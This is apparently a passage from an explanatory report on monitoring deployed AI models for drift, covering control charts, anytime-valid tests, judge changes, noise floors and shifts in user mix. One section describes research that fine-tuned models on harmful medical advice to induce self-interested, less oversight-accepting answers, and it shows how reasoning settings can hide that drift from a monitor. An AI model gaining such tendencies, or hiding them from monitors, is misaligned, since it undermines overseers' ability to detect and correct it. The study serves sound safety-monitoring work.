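In the worked example, a CUSUM with the fixed baseline as μ₀ starts to grow after day 25, when the drift exceeds the allowance of 0.5 points. Ignoring noise, it reaches 5 on day 47, about a hundred days before the expected anomaly reaches the single-day threshold. With the rolling baseline as μ₀, the expected anomaly of 0.31 is smaller than the allowance, so the sum loses 0.19 points a day on average and keeps returning to zero. A smaller k would let it grow, but would also require a higher h to prevent false alarms. CUSUM therefore cannot make up for a reference that moves with the drift. iTeh Standards'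 *Control charts*, a summary of the international standard for these charts, defines the method as one that subtracts a target or reference value from each observation.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gives recent readings more weight:

E(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)E(t − 1)

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives older readings more weight. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, λ = 2/(w + 1) produces the same long-run control limits as a moving average of w readings. For a 30-day average, λ is about 0.065. The weighted average then has a standard deviation of 0.18 points, so the three-sigma limits are 0.55 points above and below the target. Without noise, the slow drift would cross the upper limit on day 41.

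An EWMA also needs a reference. In JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform*, the chart starts at a target value, and errors in that target matter more because the chart is sensitive. A fixed baseline averaged over 30 days has a standard error of 0.18 points, as large as the noise in the EWMA. Allowing for both sources of error widens the limit to about 0.77 points and delays the crossing to day 53. Engineers can also use an EWMA as the baseline and compare each new reading with it, but it then absorbs slow drift as other rolling baselines do.

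*KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM at three thresholds on models that predict disease risk, using 48 simulated runs with a shift halfway through. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. However, the average detection delay rose from 1.5 monitoring windows to 2.9, and the chart detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41. The averages exclude runs in which the chart missed the shift, so they understate how much the higher threshold slows detection.

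*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM within single replies to find where a language model starts making things up. Adding up the evidence from successive tokens (words or pieces of words) shortened the detection delay by 4.5 tokens (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1). Replacing a simple score for each token with a better one shortened it by 12.9 tokens. A better test may also help monitors of daily scores more than a better chart would, although this experiment covers a much shorter timescale.

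Some versions of CUSUM adjust their threshold automatically. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, a 2025 paper on groups of interacting AI agents, describes one that keeps adjusting the threshold, h, until alarms occur at a chosen long-run rate. The proof assumes a period without drift. If a monitor kept adjusting h during slow drift, the threshold could rise along with the deviations, and the monitor could miss the drift, as it could with a rolling baseline.

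### Tests that remain valid under daily checking

CUSUM and EWMA charts make false alarms rarer, but over a long enough time one is still almost certain. Anytime-valid tests give a stronger guarantee:

P(an alarm ever sounds, if nothing has gone wrong) ≤ δ

The operator chooses δ, say 5%, which applies to all the checks together, from the first day to the last. The test uses a sequence of confidence intervals wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true value. With an ordinary 95% interval, the guarantee holds for only one check.

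*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library Glide, illustrates the difference with a simulated AI assistant. Each week, an AI judge scores 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The true hallucination rate is 28%, and the operator wants an alarm if it exceeds 30%. Over 50 weeks without drift, using a separate interval for each week produced four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor produced none.

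In a second simulation, the true rate climbed from 28% to 63% over 30 weeks. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before the climb began. The anytime-valid monitor did not give one until week 38. The true rate had passed 30% in week 18 and was about 55% by week 38. The δ of 30% was much looser than most operators would accept, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarm further. These are single simulated runs, so the exact weeks mean little, but 20 weeks is a long delay to accept to avoid false alarms.

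Part of the delay occurs because the monitor compares the limit with the average rate since monitoring began, and the low rates in the early weeks hold that average down. In the simulation, the true running average did not pass 30% until week 25. The delay grows with the length of the record. If a model has run at 28% for two years and then jumps to 38%, the running average takes another 26 weeks to pass 30%, even with perfect measurements. Other anytime-valid methods test the current rate instead.

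The guarantee also depends on a reference fixed in advance, which in Glide's example is the 30% limit. If the operator replaced that limit with last month's rate, the test would control false alarms about changes since last month, and a slow drift could continue with little change to detect in any one month.

### Prediction-powered monitoring

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, while an AI judge can score thousands of replies but may be biased. Prediction-powered monitoring combines them. It takes the judge's average over many replies and corrects it with a small random sample that people have also reviewed:

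estimate = judge's rate on unreviewed replies + (human rate − judge's rate on reviewed replies)

Suppose the judge finds errors in 12% of 1,500 unreviewed replies. In another 100 replies, human reviewers find 15 errors and the judge finds 11, so the correction adds 4 points and the estimate is 16%. If they disagree on only six of those 100 replies, the standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 for the human reviews alone. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier, but the correction removes its bias on average. The method can also give the judge less weight when it often disagrees with the reviewers.

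*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with an anytime-valid test. Before deployment, the monitor estimates the model's normal error rate, R₀, from a calibration sample. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds the upper bound on R₀ by more than a tolerance.

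The reference is fixed, and uncertainty about it delays the alarm. With a 5% error allowance, one standard formula for the upper bound adds 3.9 points to R₀ for 1,000 calibration examples and 1.2 points for 10,000.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered benchmark questions. At each step the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. The questions became harder from step 200. The true average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 when the monitor used only the known answers. The alarm came earlier with a stronger judge, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest judge. In separate runs without a harmful shift, false alarms stayed below the target.

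The judge shortened a 250-step delay by about 30 steps. The delay was still long because the monitor needs a lot of evidence to rule out chance at every step, and because the average includes the period before the change. In an image-classification experiment, a method that used no human labels never raised the alarm during the test, so even a few labels can be valuable.

Labels also have to arrive promptly. *What Changed* (2026) tested a detector that normally needed 1,300 samples to detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It needed 2,300 when labels came 1,000 samples late and 3,300 when they came 2,000 samples late. Late labels did not slow its detection of changes in the inputs, because that part of the test doesn't use labels. If a company takes two weeks to review conversations, any alarm that depends on those reviews will probably come about two weeks late.

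### Experiments with fixed and sliding references

Based on the worked example, a fixed reference should measure how far a system has drifted, while a sliding one should mainly detect when it changes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used both, though on different data. For public artificial data streams, the paper compared each block of 5,000 observations with the 5,000 just before it. In three of the families of streams, the best test signalled every change with a typical delay of one or two sample steps, and its signal disappeared in the stable periods between changes.

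One experiment with a fixed reference used a table of about 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Some of the labels were changed artificially, and 50 successive blocks of the table were compared with one unchanging sample. When 5 to 10% of the labels were changed, the best test flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. The test statistic also had a correlation of 0.94 with the size of the drift. When less than 0.6% of the labels were changed, the same test detected essentially no drift. The false-alarm rate of 3.2% may be somewhat too low, because some of the unaffected blocks were also used to set the threshold.

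Three other tests flagged nearly every block, affected or not. Pullu and colleagues traced one test's failure to columns resembling identification numbers, which differed between the reference and the later rows regardless of drift. A fixed reference is useful only for quantities that would stay the same in a healthy system.

Both parts of the study fit the worked example, but they cannot show which reference is better because they differ in their data, the sizes of the changes and the measures of success. A fair comparison would run both references on the same stream, at the same false-alarm rate, and measure detection delay separately for sudden and slow changes.

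*Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of wireless networks, comes closer. It compares models continually refitted on a trailing window with models that use all the data since the last detected change. In one scenario, the resource cost was 1.43 with the trailing window and 1.23 with the paper's adaptive method, and lengthening the window did not close the gap. However, this comparison measures how poor predictions affect resource cost, not how quickly drift is detected.

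The same study shows why an average delay can mislead. In a scenario with two changes, the detector caught the mild first change in about half the runs. In the other half, it raised no alarm until the second change, 5,000 samples later. The average delay describes neither group of runs, and someone who saw only the late alarm would probably blame the wrong change.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) doubt that such comparisons can show much on real data. In their example, a mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. A detector that splits the record in the middle compares averages only about 5 apart, so the measured drift depends on where the windows lie. Researchers rarely know when changes happened in real streams, so they often judge a detector by whether a model that retrains after each alarm becomes more accurate. But frequent retraining helps anyway, so a detector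 that raises many false alarms can score well. In the paper's tests on 11 data streams, ordinary models without drift detection often did better than those with it.

There seems to be no published experiment comparing the detection delays and false alarms of fixed and rolling baselines on the same record from a deployed language model. Such a comparison would be possible where the dates of faults are known. Anthropic has published the dates of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, so anyone with daily scores from those months could test each baseline on them and count the days between each change and the alarm.

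## Measurement noise and changes in the measuring tool

A test score can change even when the model has not, because repeated answers vary by chance or because the tester has altered the test. A baseline cannot reveal drift smaller than the noise floor, which is how much repeated measurements differ when nothing has changed. If a new grader lowers every score by four points, a comparison with last year's scores will wrongly suggest that the model got worse.

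### How much repeated answers vary

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two small models, 20 or 30 times each. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and at zero a model should in principle always give the same reply to the same prompt. Even at zero, the number of different replies was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, or about seven and three different replies to a prompt sent 30 times. Small rewordings of the prompt raised the figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every reply was different even when the prompt stayed the same.

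Nicholson counted two replies as different if their wording differed at all, even if they were paraphrases of the same correct answer. The figures are therefore little help in estimating how much a pass rate would vary, but they show that one reply is a poor record of a model's behaviour, even at temperature zero.

Vasilyev measured scores instead of wording. When the same Claude or Gemini configuration scored a presidential action twice on one day, the two scores differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Across all five configurations, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. The actions were months or years old, so a day's news is unlikely to explain the gap. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but kept the same order for both runs within a day, and considers the new order the most likely cause. The noise floor has to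 include everything that normally varies between measurements, because a floor based only on same-day differences would have made every chatbot appear to drift overnight.

Scores that the same Claude or Gemini chatbot gave 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Scores from different chatbots on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88, so switching chatbots usually changed a judgment more than waiting 25 days. The exceptions were the two effort settings of Claude Opus 5, which differed from each other by only 0.38, and Mistral, whose service changed partway through. The study covered a single month and used one English prompt for the actions. Stable judgments may also still be wrong.

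### Kaplan's null test

Kaplan measured the noise floor of a test for harmful tendencies and the smallest drift the test could detect. The test used stems, which are questions designed to reveal one tendency each. Thirty stems tested self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks resources or access its task does not require. Another thirty tested whether it accepts human oversight. Each stem had six paraphrases, for a total of 180 prompts per tendency. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, without paraphrasing them. Another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each reply as aligned or not.

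In the null test, a model answers every question twice under the same conditions. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

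Kaplan then separated the noise by source. The classifier contributed 2 to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, while the models' randomness contributed 73 to 96%. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better classifier would. New questions help more than extra paraphrases of existing ones, because a model tends to answer all six versions of a question the same way. In some comparisons, this correlation made the variance three times as large as it would have been with independent replies.

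The smallest detectable drift is the change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level:

smallest detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two measurements. The 1.96 limits false alarms and the 0.84 limits misses. For Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning on, the smallest detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 points, because the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its results varied little. With reasoning off, and for Llama 3.1 8B, it was 6.5 to 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many stems, and detecting a 5-point drift in the noisier settings would take 50 to 140 stems.

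Comparing the rates of rare failures requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. For the medical assistant in the earlier examples, detecting a rise in dangerous errors from 0.10% to 0.22% would take about 17,000 graded answers from each period.

### Drift that reasoning hides

To test the method on drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The dose was the share of those answers that was subtly harmful. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. The table shows the change in the rate of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

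| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At a dose of 75%, Qwen showed no detectable drift with reasoning on, and the confidence interval ruled out a change of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model's share of aligned answers was 30 points lower. It also gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions, versus 2% with reasoning on. Readings of the model's internal activity had moved 71% of the way to their level at the full dose.

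A few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift at the 75% dose. Kaplan's possible explanations include that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning may let the model's original safety training take effect again. Even a precise baseline measured with reasoning on is of little use for detecting drift in a product that runs with reasoning off, so a monitor needs a separate baseline for each setting that users have.

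The choice of baseline also affected the results. Even fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the models' refusal rate on harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. If Kaplan had used the unmodified models as the baseline, this drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

Unanswered questions can hide a change too. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, without any fine-tuning. Qwen's self-interest score barely moved, but the model used up its token limit without answering 55 of 790 questions. When the exchanges were correct instead, it answered all 790. A pass rate that covers only completed answers would miss this difference. Weather records can have a similar gap. WMO warns that observers may be more likely to skip a snow report on days without snow.

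Kaplan's study tested two small open-weight models with deliberately induced drift. It used a single training run for most doses and did not test closed models or providers' updates. Scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and the null test did not measure this variation. The exact figures may not apply to a large hosted model, but anyone who can query a model twice can run a null test on it.

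### How many prompts, repeats and days

No single number replaces the thirty years of a climate normal, because the right size depends on the smallest change worth detecting. When the baseline and the current period use the same prompts, the squared standard error of the difference is roughly

SE² = v/m + (w/m)(1/R₀ + 1/R₁) + d(1/D₀ + 1/D₁)

m is the number of prompts. R₀ and R₁ are the numbers of answers per prompt in the baseline and current periods, and D₀ and D₁ are the numbers of days. The variance of repeated answers to one prompt is w. The variance v allows for a change that affects some prompts more than others, and d accounts for anything that shifts all the scores on a given day, such as a different server.

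Suppose a tester wants to detect a fall of 3 percentage points in a pass rate. The standard error must be no more than 3/2.8, or 1.07 points. A pilot gives w = 1,500, v = 100 and d = 1, in squared percentage points. The tester asks 400 prompts once a day and compares the latest seven days with a 30-day baseline:

SE² = 100/400 + (1,500/400)(1/30 + 1/7) + 1 × (1/30 + 1/7) = 0.25 + 0.66 + 0.18 = 1.09

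The standard error is 1.04 points and the smallest detectable fall is 2.9, so the design is just large enough. With the same assumptions, other designs give these results:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt each day | Baseline, in days | Current period, in days | Smallest detectable fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 30 | 7 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 30 | 7 | 3.2 |
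| 200 | 1 | 30 | 7 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 300 | 7 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 6.4 |

Making the baseline ten times as long improves the result only slightly, because the short current period contributes most of the noise. For the same number of queries, new prompts are more useful than repeats. Comparing a single day with the baseline would miss most moderate declines. In this example, a sensible baseline would be about 400 prompts, asked once a day for two to four weeks. Similarly, WMO reports that for most climate averages, 10 to 12 years of data predict future conditions about as well as 30 years.

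Adding prompts does not reduce the d term, because d affects all of them at once. If every measurement in the baseline comes from one afternoon, the tester cannot estimate d.

A small baseline also makes later results correlated, because they share its error. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) compared several modified versions of a model with one set of reference answers. With a single reference answer per prompt, the versions' scores had a correlation of 0.49. Averaging two reference answers reduced it to 0.12. Similarly, if a monitoring baseline covers only one month, a high score in that month by chance could make the next twelve months look like a decline.

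### Homogeneity in climate records

Larger samples reduce random error but not the error caused by a lasting shift in the measuring tool. Climatologists face this problem whenever a station moves or gets a new instrument. WMO recommends calculating normals only from homogeneous data, which are free of such shifts. A weather service can use only stations with homogeneous data, or it can adjust the older data. In many countries, few stations have gone unchanged for thirty years, so adjustment is often necessary.

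For example, a station in a small town may close in 1995 when a new one opens at a nearby airport. Climatologists can join the two records if the sites are similar enough or if they can estimate the difference between them. WMO's *Managing changes* describes running the old and new systems in parallel as the best practice. Climatologists can then use the overlap to find the transfer function, which converts one system's readings into the other's. In the simplest case, the function adds or subtracts a constant. If the new thermometer reads 0.3°C higher on average during the overlap, climatologists subtract 0.3°C from its readings.

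The difference between the old and new instruments' readings may vary with the weather, so a few days of overlap are not enough. WMO's guide to meteorological instruments suggests two full seasonal cycles as a useful compromise when an automatic station replaces an older one. Twelve months may be enough for wind, and tropical regions may need less time than mountains.

Sometimes the simplest solution is to keep using the old procedure. If observers used to take readings only at 9:00 and 15:00, WMO prefers to calculate the daily average from those two hours, even when an automatic station can report continuously. Other records are very hard to join even with adjustment, such as wind speeds that observers at many older stations estimated by eye and those measured by instruments.

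In AI monitoring, a new judge model is like a new instrument, and an edited scoring prompt is like a new observing procedure. A changed temperature or reasoning setting is harder to classify. If the tester changes it only for the test, the record is no longer homogeneous. If the provider changes the default for everyone, users experience the difference too, and it counts as drift. Changing these settings can have a large effect on results. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen fine-tuned on correct advice gave the aligned self-interest answer 84% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. A tester who switched reasoning on halfway through a record would see that difference as an improvement, even though the model had not changed.

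### New judges and edited scoring prompts

Kaplan's finding that the classifier adds little noise applies only while the classifier stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges grade 2,377 student essays. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and the two models in every pair differed in severity. The largest difference was 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. If a school had switched between those two judges from one year group to the next, its scores could have fallen by 133 points even though the essays were equally good.

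Agreement with human graders does not rule out such a shift. All 12 judges had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores for the same Brazilian essays differed by up to 219 points. Newer judges are not necessarily more accurate, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges in two model families and found only one upgrade that clearly improved accuracy.

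A new judge can change the ranking and spread of scores as well as their average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to older and newer versions of three open-weight judges. The new Qwen judge was mainly more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which changed the rank of many proposals. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one.

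These problems need different remedies. Zhang and Yang recommend calibrating a judge that has only become stricter or more lenient, re-scoring old material when the judge's ranking has changed, and rejecting a judge that no longer distinguishes good work from bad. They propose a trial of about 200 judge calls to find out which remedy applies. They formalised the trial's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the trial also gave plausible diagnoses for two later pairs of hosted judges.

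Editing the scoring prompt can affect scores as much as replacing the judge. In *Who Drifted*, a new judge version moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while stricter instructions to the same judge lowered some ratings by up to 0.15 for assistant replies and 0.23 for summaries. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading rules without changing their meaning, the order of the judges from lenient to severe changed considerably in English but only a little in Portuguese.

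A judge behind an API can change without notice, so the tester should regularly have it re-score a fixed set of stored replies. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version differences, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. In *Who Drifted*, a monitor that re-scored one of 200 stored items for every five new assistant replies detected the new judge version in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 items and one re-score for every twenty replies, it detected the change in only four runs. Sparse checks can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When the simulated judge became much harsher, the monitor with 50 items attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

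### Re-scoring stored replies

If the tester has kept the old replies, the new judge can score them too. Let B be the average score in the baseline period and C the current average, with a subscript for the judge. The apparent change then has two parts:

C_new − B_old = (C_new − B_new) + (B_new − B_old)

Suppose the old judge passed 60% of the baseline replies. The new judge passes 56% of those same replies when it re-scores them, and 54% of the current ones. Of the six-point drop in the recorded pass rate, four points come from the change of judge and two from the model.

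Re-scoring a sample of the baseline replies takes less work than re-scoring all of them, but it is less precise. If the judges disagree on 10% of 400 stored replies, the standard error of the estimated four-point shift is about 1.6 points. Re-scoring every baseline reply avoids this sampling error and the need to assume that the new judge shifts all replies equally. That assumption is risky. With Zhang and Yang's Gemma judges, a correction based on weak replies would have the wrong sign for strong ones. The replies scored by both judges should therefore include weak and strong ones, much as two thermometers should be compared in both summer and winter.

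A correction can work well for averages and still fail for individual replies. Calibration with a sample of human-graded essays reduced Sunkavalli's false 133-point decline to almost nothing, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays. For Zhang and Yang's Qwen and Gemma judges, even a straight-line conversion fitted to all the scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores shifted. A company that uses scores to decide which replies to block or which candidates to shortlist should re-score each reply or candidate.

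Kaplan re-scored stored replies with a more detailed judge that used a seven-point scale, and the new scores also showed no drift at the 75% dose with reasoning on. Re-scoring is impossible if the tester saved only the scores or had to delete the replies for privacy reasons. It also cannot correct for a changed temperature or reasoning setting, because the old replies do not show what the model would have written under the new setting. To connect results from two settings, the tester has to run the same model under both while it is still available.

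The new judge may introduce errors. It may mark an old answer wrong because the facts have since changed, unless the tester supplies the date or the correct answer from that time. A judge like the new Mistral one would give almost every period the same score and hide real drift. The old judge may also become unavailable before the tester can compare the two. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 graded the Portuguese essays, but the provider withdrew access to the model before it could grade the English ones.

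Re-scoring makes the record consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores both periods, but this is true only of a constant error, not of one that grows with the failure rate. Kaplan's classifier flagged only 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice, and none of the correct ones. If it missed the same share everywhere, the measured rate of 42% at the 75% dose would mean a true rate of about 55%, and every measured increase in harmful advice would be about a quarter too small.

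## When the users change

Even if the model and the grader stay the same, an average score can shift because people start asking different questions. The baseline and the current score then come from different populations of requests, so the record is not stationary.

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses 2% of coding requests and 10% of health questions. In the baseline month, 70% of requests are about code and 30% about health, so the overall refusal rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. A year later the two topics have equal shares, and the rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0%. The model treats every request as it did before, so the rise of 1.6 points is a mix effect, which is a change in an overall rate caused by a change in who is asking or what they ask.

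Now suppose the company has also made the model less cautious, so that it refuses 1% of coding requests and 8% of health questions. With equal shares, the overall rate is 4.5%, a rise of 0.1 points, even though the model now refuses less often on both topics. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the company samples 10,000 requests in each period, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so it cannot distinguish the rise from chance.

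Climatologists face a similar problem when the set of weather stations changes. If several mountain stations close, the average reading rises even though no place has become warmer. Climatologists largely avoid this by averaging each station's anomaly, which is its difference from its own normal. A monitor can do the same with topics by comparing coding requests with past coding requests and health questions with past health questions.

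### Kitagawa's decomposition

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955. She wanted to compare death rates between populations with different mixes of ages, because a country with many old people can have a high overall death rate even if its people are healthy at every age.

Let w be a topic's share of requests in the baseline period and r its refusal rate, and let w′ and r′ be the current values. The overall rates are Σwr and Σw′r′. Adding and subtracting Σwr′, the rate that the current model would have with the old mix of requests, splits the change into two parts:

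Σw′r′ − Σwr = Σw(r′ − r) + Σ(w′ − w)r′

The first sum is the behaviour effect and the second is the mix effect. In the example, the current model would refuse 3.1% of the old mix (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8%). The behaviour effect is 3.1 − 4.4 = −1.3 points, and the mix effect is 4.5 − 3.1 = +1.4 points.

Adding and subtracting Σw′r instead, the rate that the old model would have with the current mix, gives a different split:

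Σw′r′ − Σwr = Σw′(r′ − r) + Σ(w′ − w)r

The old model would refuse 6.0% of current requests, so the behaviour effect is now −1.5 points and the mix effect is +1.6. Kitagawa avoided choosing between the two periods' weights by averaging them.

| Weights for the behaviour effect | Behaviour effect | Mix effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | −1.3 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Current mix | −1.5 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
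| Average of the two | −1.4 | +1.5 | +0.1 |

All three splits are arithmetically correct. Using the old mix gives the effect the model change would have had on the baseline month's requests, and using the current mix gives its effect on today's requests. The current mix gives the larger effect because health questions, where refusals fell most, make up a larger share of requests today. With 10,000 requests per period, the standard error of the −1.3 points is about 0.25, so a change that does not show up in the overall rate is easy to detect once the topics are separated.

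The two versions can even have opposite signs. If refusals had risen from 2% to 3% for coding and fallen from 10% to 8% for health, the behaviour effect would be +0.1 points with the old mix and −0.5 with the current one. The result can therefore depend on a choice of formula that many readers would not notice. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025), for example, gives a formula that weights the behaviour effect by the second population's mix. In the earlier refusal example, listing the current period second gives −1.5 points, while listing it first gives +1.3 because the subtraction is also reversed.

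### Fixed baskets and chained indices

Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, and the quantities in the basket act as weights. A Laspeyres index uses the quantities people bought in the base period, a Paasche index uses current quantities, and other indices average the two. In the refusal example, the topics are the goods and their refusal rates are the prices. *A Note on the Decomposition Technique of Economic Indices* (Mori, Sugano and colleagues, 2011) adapts Kitagawa's method to indices made up of several components.

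A fixed basket becomes outdated as people's purchases change, much as a fixed reference period does as the climate changes. Statistical agencies can respond by chaining, which means measuring inflation over a short period with one basket, updating the basket for the next period, and linking the results. A monitor could similarly calculate a behaviour effect each month with the latest mix and add up the monthly effects.

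Chaining keeps the weights recent, but the result depends on the path between the two dates. Suppose the mix and the refusal rates change as in the example and then both return to their original values. If each step is weighted by its starting mix, the behaviour effect is −1.3 points in the first step and +1.5 in the second. The chained total is +0.2 points when it should be zero, and each repeat of the cycle adds another 0.2. Economists call this error chain drift. With a fixed basket, the effects are −1.3 and +1.3, which cancel. The effects also cancel with average weights in this case, but not on every path.

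### How far users have moved

Real products undergo changes at least as large as those in the example. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues tracked the chatbot's use from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Early users were disproportionately male, but that gap narrowed greatly. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the study randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. The share of requests unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later.

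OpenAI has since published a longer series, which covers July 2024 to September 2026 and uses a language model to classify a million messages from each month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its spreadsheets. Some of the largest changes were:

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
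| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Changes of this size could easily look like drift. Suppose, for illustration, that an unchanged model fails on 30% of programming, maths and data requests and on 5% of everything else. With the real shares from the table, its overall failure rate would fall from 8.4% to 6.2%. The company might announce that the model had improved, when in fact users had asked fewer hard questions.

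The mix of users can change faster within one country than the global figures suggest. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from users aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. A monitor for one country therefore needs weights based on that country's users.

Some of the decline in coding may come from users moving to other products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI says the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. If programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex, they disappear from the data even if they use AI more than before.

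Anthropic (2026) observed such a move among its own users. *Learning curves*, its March report on how people use Claude, compared a million conversations on Claude.ai from 5 to 12 February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, partly because coding was moving to the interface that developers use. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break in February, and new sign-ups were bringing in more casual users. The break is seasonal and the new users may stay, but two one-week samples are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

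Anthropic later began sampling conversations every day, and in its June report (Anthropic, 2026) it found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If a model refused 10% of personal requests and 2% of all others, its refusal rate would rise from 4.8% on weekdays to almost 6.0% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a baseline from mid-April would not represent the rest of the year well.

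The usage data, like any long record, also have measurement problems. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that OpenAI's latest release increased the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated earlier months. In the new series, the share of messages unrelated to work was 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the old figure for June 2025, above 70%, with the new one for September 2026 would suggest that personal use had declined. Similarly, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports a smaller increase in information-seeking than the earlier data showed. A monitor that takes its weights from published data should use the same release for both periods.

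### Reweighting requests

A monitor can remove the mix effect by reweighting individual requests. In the refusal example, coding fell from 70% to 50% of requests and health questions rose from 30% to 50%, so each current coding request counts as 70/50 = 1.4 requests and each health question as 30/50 = 0.6. The weighted refusal rate is 3.1%, which the monitor can compare directly with the baseline of 4.4%.

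Banks do the reverse when they check models that predict whether borrowers will repay. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) reweights the reference period to resemble current borrowers and recalculates how well the model would have separated good borrowers from bad ones. If the result is close to the model's current performance, the population has probably become harder to judge. If a gap remains, the mix of borrowers cannot explain all of the decline. In the refusal example, the reweighted baseline is 6.0% and the current figure is 4.5%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

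Borrowers differ in too many ways to sort into a simple table of groups, so the framework trains a classifier to tell which period each record came from and uses it to calculate the weights. If the classifier's AUROC (a measure of how well it separates the two periods) is near 0.5, it does no better than guessing, so there is little change in the mix of borrowers to correct.

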